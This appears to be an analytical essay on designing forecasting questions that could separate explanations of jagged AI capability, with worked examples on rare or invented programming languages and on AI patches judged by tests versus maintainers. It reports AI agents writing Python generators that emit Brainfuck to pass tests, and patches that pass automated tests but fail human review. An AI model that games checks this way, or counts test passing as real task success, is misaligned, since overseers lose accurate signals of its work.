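# Forecasting questions for 2026–2028 that can separate explanations of uneven AI capability

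## Rival explanations of uneven AI ability, and when a forecast can tell them apart

AI systems do some kinds of work far better than others, and the pattern does not match what people find difficult. Researchers call this jaggedness. Competing explanations attribute it to how easily a program can check the answers, how many examples of the work exist, or where AI companies spend their money. These explanations lead to different expectations about what AI will do well by the end of 2028.

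Forecasting offers a way to choose between rival explanations. A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. If two explanations imply clearly different probabilities for the event, it is a discriminating question, and the answer is evidence for one explanation over the other. A typical question about AI is not discriminating because it asks how high some score will go, and every explanation implies that the score will rise.

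Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a recent example of uneven ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking it to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this exist. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Cross-checks of the scholarship found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out every fault, but the model then fixed each one in minutes.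 He was not sure how much of this was weakness in the model, how much was a difference in taste, and how much was his own failure to say what he wanted.

People are uneven too, so any measure of jaggedness needs a baseline. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses human performance. It converts a model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average, and caps extreme values (at 3, for example). Its jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those z-scores across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scores above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its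 J is 0.91.

That looks like a model becoming smoother, but the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise, while the puzzle score could still rise. The competition has only 15 problems, and a perfect paper would give a z-score of about 2.5. The example only illustrates the method, but anyone who writes a forecasting question about "the gap" between two abilities will face the same problem.

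### The competing explanations

The best-known explanation, verifiability, is that AI improves fastest where checking an answer is quick, cheap and reliable. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
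2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a cruder check would only pass or fail them.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. When an automatic check does the scoring, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If all five conditions hold, a model can go through many training steps and learn a lot from each. A new diet is at the other extreme, because finding out whether it works takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

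Wei's evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Nearly all of them are easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the record includes almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. As Wei observes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. He also forecasts that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved "in the next few years". Unless somebody decides beforehand which problems count as solvable, any that remain unsolved could be dismissed as unsolvable.

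A task can also become faster to check if someone supplies an answer key or a good set of test cases, as Wei points out. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, easy checks help in two ways: companies can train models on them, and a model can use them while working, trying again until the check passes. A model with rather poor judgment can complete very large software projects that way. So if a tester lets the model run the checker during the test, a high score may reflect repeated attempts more than anything the model learned in training.

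Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, started from much the same idea. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he says a task must let a new attempt start, allow many attempts, and have an automatic process that can reward them. By the spring of 2026 he had added a second factor. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) attributes jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". The second factor is the effort explanation, that AI is strongest where laboratories have chosen to spend money, staff and computing power. Code is valuable, so laboratories build many training environments for it. Plenty of equally checkable tasks were probably left out of training because skill at them would not be useful enough. He also traces a jump in GPT-4's chess ability to somebody's decision to add chess data. As an example of the resulting unevenness, he describes a model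 that can refactor a 100,000-line codebase but advises a man who wants to wash his car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away.

In a neater formula attributed to Karpathy, a spike in capability roughly equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula comes from a language model's summary of his talk, which he posted and labelled as model-generated (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). The edited transcript below the summary has only the looser "plus". The two versions lead to different forecasts for a checkable task that no laboratory cares about, which should show no spike if the factors multiply and a modest one if they add.

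Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, even writing, which a council of language models could judge. He suspects that models lack taste in code because nobody has yet given them a good enough reward for it, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to their acquiring it. If he is right, checkability depends partly on what laboratories do to create it, and the verifiability explanation begins to overlap with the effort explanation.

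The data explanation attributes uneven ability to the supply of examples. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. Evaluation metrics overlap with verifiability, so their argument is not purely about data. Models train mostly on records of behaviour, such as text and images, which contain few traces of the thinking behind it. The paper's list of missing abilities includes noticing one's own mistakes, switching strategy, learning over a lifetime and understanding other people.

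Mineault and colleagues give an example that is hard to explain with the simpler theories. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a mate in one move. The pages worked, and users could drag the pieces across the board, but the positions were often illegal. Yet chess data is plentiful, and a program can check a position instantly. One model had even imported a chess library that could have done this check. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the habit of checking their own work.

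Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, holds a broader version of the view. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she traces the unevenness to the limits of learning from language and reports that models struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. Researchers at Apple found that scores dropped when they added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Newer models may well handle such details correctly, but Mitchell's claim is about the general pattern.

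The tacit-knowledge explanation holds that AI stays weak at skills people acquire by practice and cannot put into words, because a model has nothing to study. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes close to this position from economics. It sorts work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result. Work for which both costs are prohibitive falls in the paper's Pure Tacit Zone. Its Human Artisan Zone, which covers work that is hard to automate but that people can verify, is more useful for a forecaster. A taster who can name a vineyard and a year from one sip might belong there, since the label shows whether the answer is right and no book teaches the skill. The verifiability explanation predicts that AI will catch up with that taster once somebody sets up the practice for it, and the tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that it won't.

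Which knowledge is tacit also changes over time. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn their own unwritten knowledge into training data for their replacements.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that AI is weak where its practice tasks differ from the real work. This simulation-gap explanation comes from robotics. The company Figure collected what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours by training a simulated robot to walk, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the floor stays still while a hammer pushes and slips against the hand, and a small error in the simulated forces can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer. Programming languages have exact rules,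 and so does Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, so skill at either transfers almost perfectly from practice to real work. Nearly every office profession, however, involves dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

Lee's and Wei's explanations agree about hammering. It is easy to check whether a nail has gone in, but real hammering fails Wei's third condition because nobody can run a million hammers at once. The two explanations make different predictions only where a check runs quickly and in bulk inside an inaccurate simulation. There, the simulation-gap explanation predicts high scores in the simulation and poor performance on the job.

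The common-curve view opposes all of these explanations, holding that abilities rise together and the weak spots are merely late. *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), from the newsletter *Philosophical Multicore*, argues for something like this view. It says that AI has rapidly gained new skills for several years, and that the simplest extrapolation is that it will continue to do so. The statistical case comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large component behind the scores and a second of borderline significance.

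Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates such correlations when a benchmark's results are sparse and span a long period. A more serious problem is that a correlation between rankings does not measure the gap between tasks. If every model were superb at proofs and poor at judging poems, the two rankings could still agree perfectly. And if Wei is right that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, a set of 17 of them can provide little evidence about work that is hard to check.

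### Why success in code and mathematics fits every explanation

Each explanation of uneven AI ability relies on a predictor, a property of tasks that is supposed to determine how well AI does them. The table roughly grades five kinds of work on the five predictors above. The grades are judgments, and those for laboratory effort are partly guesses, since companies rarely disclose what they train on.

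| Work | Quick automatic check | Many written examples | Heavy laboratory effort | Skill mostly written down | Practice resembles the real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mathematical proof | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Commentary on poems | no | yes | probably little | partly | partly |
| Hammering, by a robot | yes | no | some | no | no |
| Running a small business | slow | some | probably little | partly | no |

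AI has advanced most in the first two rows, but these rows are identical, so they alone cannot show which column explains the progress. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and more data of the same sort does not solve it. For example, another solved theorem supports all five explanations and the common-curve view about equally.

The lower rows are more promising because their entries differ. Commentary on poems has many examples but no automatic check, so the data and verifiability explanations predict different results. Hammering is the reverse, with few examples and an automatic check. Even these tasks differ on several predictors at once, so a cleaner design uses a matched pair of tasks that differ on one predictor and are as alike as possible on the rest.

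### How much one answer can teach

Suppose a forecaster asks whether, by the end of 2028, a panel of literature teachers will prefer AI commentary on new poems to commentary by published critics at least half the time in a blind comparison. To use invented numbers, a forecaster who holds the data explanation might give a yes a probability of 0.8, and one who holds the verifiability explanation might give it 0.3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under the data explanation divided by its probability under the verifiability explanation. It is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, for a yes and 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, for a no.

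To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

For someone who starts at even odds, a yes raises the odds of the data explanation to 2.67 to 1, a probability of about 73% (2.67 / 3.67), and a no lowers them to 0.29 to 1, or about 22%. Someone who starts at 10% would end at about 23% after the same yes. The likelihood ratio is better to report than these probabilities because the two people can agree on how strong the evidence was, even though they still disagree about how likely the explanation is.

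A more common question is whether the top score on some mathematics benchmark will pass a given mark. The probability of a yes might be 0.9 under one explanation and 0.85 under the other. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a yes raises the probability of the first to only 51%. A no lowers it to 40%, but there is only a one in eight chance of a no. The question may be well worth asking for other reasons, such as planning, but it provides almost no evidence about why AI is good at mathematics.

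A laboratory's training choices can also make a good question worse at separating the explanations. In the poem example, suppose there is a 30% chance that some company hires many critics to grade AI commentary and trains a model on the grades, and that success then has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation. The probability of a yes rises from 0.8 to 0.83 under the data explanation (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) and from 0.3 to 0.48 under the verifiability explanation (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9).

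| Question | Chance of yes, data explanation | Chance of yes, verifiability explanation | Data explanation after a yes | Data explanation after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary on poems | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 22% |
| Top score on a mathematics benchmark | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| Commentary on poems, with a possible hidden training effort | 0.83 | 0.48 | 63% | 25% |

A yes is now much weaker evidence, because a secret training programme could have produced it. In this example, a failure is still almost as strong evidence as before, even when nobody outside the companies knows what they tried.

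A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations at a time. The effort explanation might imply the same probability of 0.3 for the poems as the verifiability explanation. The answer would then not change the odds between them, and forecasters would need other questions to separate the two.

### What makes a question resolvable

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules for how and when it gets its answer. At a minimum, they specify the source used to settle the question, a date, a threshold, and a fallback in case the source disappears or nobody produces the result.

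Ordinary predictions tend to leave most of this out. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two forecasts by the researcher Ege Erdil for 2027: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks like folding laundry at "roughly human speed". In conversation these are perfectly clear. As questions they would end in an argument. "Any" game, read strictly, means that one obscure failure refutes the forecast, and "roughly" could cover half of human speed or nine-tenths of it. Neither forecast says who would run the test. A version of the first that could resolve might read:

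> By 31 December 2027, will an AI system finish at least 16 of 20 single-player games that a tester draws at random from those released on Steam after the system's last update? The system may see and hear only what a player would, and may act only through the standard controls. To finish a game, it must reach the ending, or the goal its makers state, within three times the median time of five people new to the game. The answer is yes if an organisation independent of the system's developer runs such a test by 31 December 2027 and publishes a success, with full recordings, by 30 June 2028. The answer is no if at least one independent organisation publishes such a test by then and none reports a success. If nobody publishes such a test by then, the question is void.

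The last sentence is needed because many questions resolve as no by default when nothing has happened. If nobody runs the test, a no would reflect only what testers found interesting in 2027, but it would be mistaken for a fact about AI.

### From an explanation to a probability

Even with good rules, none of the explanations yet implies a number. The phrase "the next few years" has no end date. Lee doubts there will be "massive disruption" in 2027 or 2028, but gives no threshold for what would count as massive.

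Mineault and colleagues compare the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes 50% of the time (its time horizon) with the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. If a model ran the same risk of failure in every minute of work, the second length would be about 0.3 of the first. For leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio has stayed near 0.2, even as the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio for people is about 0.04, which Mineault and colleagues link to the human ability to notice errors and recover from them. If ordinary training data lacks that ability, the ratio should stay near 0.2 for as long as laboratories keep using the same kinds of data. A forecaster who accepts this argument could reasonably give a low probability, say 10%, to the ratio falling below 0.1 by the end of 2028. Such a fall is more plausible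 under the common-curve view.

A likelihood ratio treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, but checkability and data supply probably both matter. The comparison makes sense only if the explanations are first restated as claims that cannot both be true. For example, one claim could be that checkability accounts for more of the gap between two named groups of tasks than data supply does, and the other that data supply accounts for more.

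The hardest thing to estimate is how much practice on some tasks improves performance on others. No model can have trained on a game that came out after its last update. On a narrow reading of the verifiability explanation, a model becomes good at the tasks it has practised and at little else, so the probability for the Steam question might be 0.2. On a wide reading, practice on thousands of other games builds a general skill at games, and the model can also retry a level until it gets through, so 0.7 would be reasonable. Karpathy's original post, which MarketNews reposted at greater length, is consistent with both readings. He wrote that where a task is not verifiable, skill has to come from a hoped-for "neural net magic of generalization" or from weaker means such as imitation. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, whom Mitchell quotes in the Yale Review essay, thinks that models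 "generalize dramatically worse than people", which favours the narrow reading. The common-curve view requires the wide one. The data explanation also has a narrow and a wide reading, since a new game has no walkthroughs but its genre has thousands. The two readings of a single explanation differ as much here as the two rival explanations did over the poems, so a forecaster cannot give a probability without choosing a reading.

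## The same programming problems in common, rare and newly invented languages

Programming suits the matched-pair method because a tester can keep the problem and the check the same and change only the language. For example, the tester could ask an AI agent to write a program that counts the prime numbers up to some limit, first in Python and then in a language with few users. The tester then runs both programs on the same hidden inputs and compares their outputs. The check is equally fast and reliable in both languages, but training data contains far more Python. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, has about 200 gigabytes of Python and only about 2 of Julia and Fortran. If scores are much lower in the rare language, and stay lower through 2028, that is evidence that data matters.

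*MultiPL-E* (2022) made this kind of comparison possible on a large scale by translating two popular sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and their tests into 18 other languages. It compared three early code models, Codex, CodeGen and InCoder. Researchers still translate problems this way, but languages that are rare enough have become harder to find. Lua and R are standard examples of languages with little data, but *CangjieBench* (2026) warns that both have long histories and still appear in training data.

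### How large the gap has been

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested languages with even less training data. It translated the same problems into nine languages, including Gleam and MoonBit, which had their first usable releases in 2024. Four models attempted each problem ten times, without documentation. The table shows the percentage of correct programs for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the hardest set of 227 problems.

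| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7 | 88.9 |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the data explanation well. Both models' training data ends in October 2023, before the new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, had stable releases, and most of the models' failures in them were basic grammar errors. The middle fits less well, because o3-mini did better in Haskell than in R or Lua, although Haskell has far fewer repositories than either. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that a rare language can also benefit from resembling a common one. These models are old, so the table is better evidence about the cause of the gap than about its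 present size.

The gap was even larger in esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 problems, with six tests each, and the documentation for five such languages. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. Their best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, in Befunge-98, where programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The models had up to five rounds to correct their code for that result, using the output from running it. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

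Here too, the amount of data doesn't predict the order of the scores. Brainfuck has 2,028 tagged repositories on GitHub and Befunge-98 has 86, yet the best score in Brainfuck was 6.2%. Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays, has 11 repositories and a best score of 2.5%. Whitespace has 125 repositories, but no model solved any of the problems in it.

### The same model at 11% and at nearly 100%

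Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test in four of the five languages with a different protocol. Each model worked as an agent that could edit files, run code any number of times and reuse its earlier work, and it had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 99.7%. Under the old protocol, the same model had scored at most 11.2% in any language and 0% in Whitespace, where it now scored 100%.

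Other agents gained much less. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3%, although the two score within three points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of repairs to real Python projects. By the spring of 2026, the gap between common and rare languages ranged from almost nothing for one agent to very large for another.

The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language by hand. In one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. A defender of the data explanation can say that the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a Python task, for which data is plentiful, while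 a defender of the common-curve view can reply that finding such a route is what general ability is. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without written advice to use a generator, but 64 when it received working helper code.

Results also depend on the choice of problems. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model tested on a set of 100 tasks wrote a valid program, but GLM-5.3 still completed 46.9% of 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to ordinary symbolic programming.

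Among languages that professionals use, the gap can be in cost rather than accuracy. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and let them see the tests. Accuracy barely differed between languages, except that Google's small Gemma model did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problem, the models wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that users pay for) in OCaml as in Python. A forecasting question that measures only accuracy, with no limit on spending, would not capture this difference.

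### What the explanations predict for 2028

The next table shows what each explanation implies about the gap between Python and three kinds of language by the end of 2028, using the same problems and tests for every language.

| Explanation | Rare language that companies want to support | Rare language with few paying users | Language invented for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | persists | persists | persists |
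| Verifiability | closes | closes | closes, if skill carries over |
| Effort | closes | persists | persists, unless companies train for such tests |
| Common-curve view | closes | closes | closes |

The verifiability explanation implies that the gap will close, because any language with an interpreter has an automatic check and therefore a training signal. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 5,369 contest problems and rewarding only programs that passed the tests. On a separate set of 499 problems, its score rose from 0 to 15% in Fortran and from 1 to 7% in OCaml. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, scored 6% in both languages. Adding each language to the training system took the researchers about an hour.

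So checks and a little effort can partly make up for scarce data, but only if the model sometimes writes a correct program, because otherwise it never receives a reward. Before this training, Qwen passed the tests on 0.09% of its attempts in Fortran, which was just enough, and the researchers also put hints about the language in the training prompts. Qwen had presumably already trained on public Fortran code, which would not exist for a newly invented language.

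The programmer Dan Luu, in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, argues for the effort explanation. Luu gave GPT-5.6 Sol the specification of zstd, a compression format, and had it write a decoder in many languages without seeing the tests. The decoders tended to be more correct and cheaper in languages more common on GitHub, though the correlation was weak to moderate. Luu suspects that obscure languages did poorly because AI companies don't build practice environments for them. That is plausible, but the data explanation predicts the same correlation. Separating the two explanations would require two rare languages with equal amounts of public code, only one of which the companies had reason to work on. Even then, nobody outside the companies would know whether they had worked on it.

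The rows for verifiability and the common-curve view are nearly the same because each pair holds checkability fixed and so can't measure how much it matters. If the gap persists, being easy to check is not sufficient for strong performance, but it might still be necessary.

### Whether only the data differs

Ronacher (2026) argues in *A Language For Agents* that an agent obviously does much better in a language its training covered, but that less obvious factors matter too. Several of these could produce a performance gap between languages even with equal amounts of training data.

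The quality of a language's tools can also affect results. A popular language has a mature compiler whose error messages often point to the mistake. Small details like this can affect a weak agent. Wu and colleagues' first test script printed a message only when a program failed, which confused two of their models, so they changed it to print "PASS" as well. They also set up the build tools for OCaml and Rust in advance so that agents would not have to configure them. Testers can do the same for any language, but researchers who skip this step will blame scarce data for some failures that come from poor tools.

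Tokenization is another possible cause. Models process text in chunks learned mostly from common text, and these chunks may suit an unusual language poorly. Sharma and Chopra checked this for Whitespace, the language where it is the greatest concern. They found that current models have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and their tokenizers could reproduce a correct program byte for byte. GPT-5.4 later scored 100%, which confirms that tokenization does not make success impossible, though it could still make programs longer and mistakes more likely.

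The lack of paying users is harder to deal with, because the languages with little training data also get little effort from AI companies. We therefore can't tell from Sharma and Chopra's 89-point gap whether the lack of data or the lack of effort is responsible. They count the lack of paying users as a strength of their benchmark, since no company has a commercial reason to train on Brainfuck and the test should stay uncontaminated.

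Esoteric languages are also awkward by design, and even people who know Brainfuck well find it miserable to use, so difficulty might explain the collapse. Sharma and Chopra answer that difficulty alone can't explain it, because AI has solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. This answer is weak because solving hard problems doesn't show that a model can cope with a hard language. They accept that proving the cause would require an artificial mini-language that some models had trained on and others had not. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Gleam and MoonBit, which look like ordinary languages, and the gap there was about as wide for the older models.

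Finally, the Python score in a pair can be too high. Solutions to well-known exercises may have leaked into training data, and more of them will be in Python than in Racket, a bias that only new problems avoid.

### Inventing a language for the test

A tester can remove several of these differences by inventing a language and revealing it, with its manual and interpreter, only when the test begins. No model can have trained on the language, and no company can have favoured it. The tester can also choose ordinary words as keywords and write error messages as helpful as Python's.

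*Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) contains an early version of the idea. The researchers described the keywords of Isabelle, a language for computer-checked proofs, in the prompt, and in one experiment replaced every keyword with a random string. This keeps the difficulty of the language constant, but an agent that recognizes the original language can work in it and swap the words at the end. A language with new rules prevents this, but it may be as awkward as Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra illustrate the trade-off in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper. Solved examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, but hardly helped in their own stranger languages. Testers can look for a language between these extremes by measuring how well human programmers learn it.

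The design also requires the agent to learn the new language from a manual before it starts work, which it doesn't need to do in Python. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent built to do this. It looks through the table of contents, opens the sections it needs, searches the manual by meaning, and runs small programs to check its understanding. An agent could fail because it is bad at learning this way, even if lack of data would not otherwise hold it back.

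Older models learned little from manuals. When Giagnorio and colleagues supplied relevant passages of the documentation for Gleam and MoonBit, syntax errors fell by 9%, compared with 15% when they supplied five similar code examples. More recent agents seem better at learning from supplied material. In January 2026, Willison (2026) asked for a program in a new language, and the first attempt did not compile. He then gave the coding agent Claude Code the project's example programs and the compiler's output, and it produced a working version. This is only one program by one user, but it agrees with the later results on esoteric languages.

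Later in 2026, Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on a puzzle game with its own tiny programming language. The models received the game and its manual but not the players' public leaderboard, and had 10 to 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles. The game scores a program on its speed and on two measures of size. On 18 puzzles, the models found 133 new best trade-offs between these scores, after people had been optimising their programs for a decade. The game is old enough that training data may include discussions of it, so this isn't a clean test of learning from a manual, but it does show that AI isn't always weak in rare languages.

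CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) gives the agent no manual for a private language, only a list of its symbols, one example program with its output, and 50 messages in which to experiment and find a solution. Nine of the first 16 models solved 5 of the 30 problems, which is exactly the number that require no knowledge of the language. The benchmark tests whether an agent can work out the language for itself, so a low score could reflect poor experimenting. For a question about training data, it is better to supply a complete manual and many examples. A short quiz can then help locate failures. If an agent can predict what programs in the new language will print but can't write its own, the problem is probably not in reading the language.

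The test materials are hard to keep secret. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so the first test shows the developer the manual and the problems. Each language can therefore be used safely for only one round of testing. Sharma and Chopra planned a private set that rotates through little-known and newly created languages, with new problems every six months from 1 November 2026.

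A company could also train a model for this kind of test without using the test language. It could generate thousands of small languages, each with a manual and an interpreter, and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems in them. Because such training could be hidden, a gap that closes is weaker evidence than one that remains, as in the example of commentary on poems.

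### A question for the end of 2028

The question below bans code generators because an agent that could run Python might write a translator once and then solve every problem in Python, so the test would mostly measure Python again. The problems also need to be hard enough that the best agents fail some of them in Python, because the test can't show a difference between two languages if an agent scores 100% in both.

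A small sample would leave the answer to luck. Suppose an agent solves 25% of the problems only in Python and 5% only in the new language, a gap of 20 points. With n problems, the standard error of the gap is

√((0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20²) / n)

With 80 problems, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 11 points either way. With 300 problems, the margin is about 6 points. Differences between languages add uncertainty, which is a reason to use more than one language.

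For example, a forecaster might put the probability of a yes at 0.6 under the data explanation, 0.5 under the effort explanation, 0.2 under the wide reading of verifiability and 0.15 under the common-curve view. A yes would then favour data over the common-curve view by a factor of 4 (0.6 / 0.15), and a no would favour the common-curve view over data by a factor of about 2 (0.85 / 0.4). Neither answer would be strong evidence for data over effort, or the reverse.

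> By 31 December 2028, will an independent test show that the best AI agent solves at least 15 percentage points fewer problems in newly invented programming languages than in Python? For a test to qualify, an organisation independent of AI developers must commission three general-purpose languages from different designers and keep them secret until the test. Each language comes with a complete manual, 20 example programs and an interpreter that reports the place and cause of errors. At least five professional programmers, after two days with the manual, must solve at least 80% as many of 20 trial problems in each language as they solve in Python. The organisation writes 300 new problems with hidden tests and assigns 100 at random to each language. Every agent attempts each problem once in Python and once in the assigned language, in separate sessions with the same limits on time, tokens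 and submissions. It has no internet access and can run code only in the language of that session. The test includes the model that each of at least three companies describes as its most capable public one. The best agent is the one with the highest Python score, which must be between 50% and 90% for the test to count. The answer is yes if that agent's Python score exceeds its score in the invented languages, across all 300 problems, by at least 15 points, and no if the difference is smaller. If several tests qualify, the latest one published by 31 December 2028 decides. If none is published by then, the answer comes from the most recent independent test with at least one previously unpublished language, a full manual and at least 80 problems attempted in both languages, under the same 15-point threshold, Python score range and ban on other languages. If no such test exists either, the question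 is void.

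## Software patches judged by tests and by maintainers

Comparing programming languages changes the supply of data, but it is also possible to keep the task and data the same and change the check. This is easy in software projects because they already check most work twice. Automatic tests run within minutes on a proposed change, known as a patch or pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads it and decides whether to merge it into the code. Tests miss many problems that a maintainer may care about. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, a 2026 study of patch quality, mentions duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and poor error handling. If AI is strong mainly where a program can check the answer, its patches should pass the tests far more often than they satisfy the maintainers.

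### METR's two comparisons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first compared test results with human review on a small scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. It could not see the human-written tests for these issues, and it passed all of them in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge, though four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four patches. The original human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

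The judges in that study worked for METR and knew that an AI had written every patch. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR instead hired four active maintainers and did not tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that OpenAI has since stopped using as a benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

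After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The difference is even larger when measured by time horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast, but the evidence that it is growing is weak. METR repeated the calculation with different models and projects.

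| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted for human patches | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at their release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest project only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

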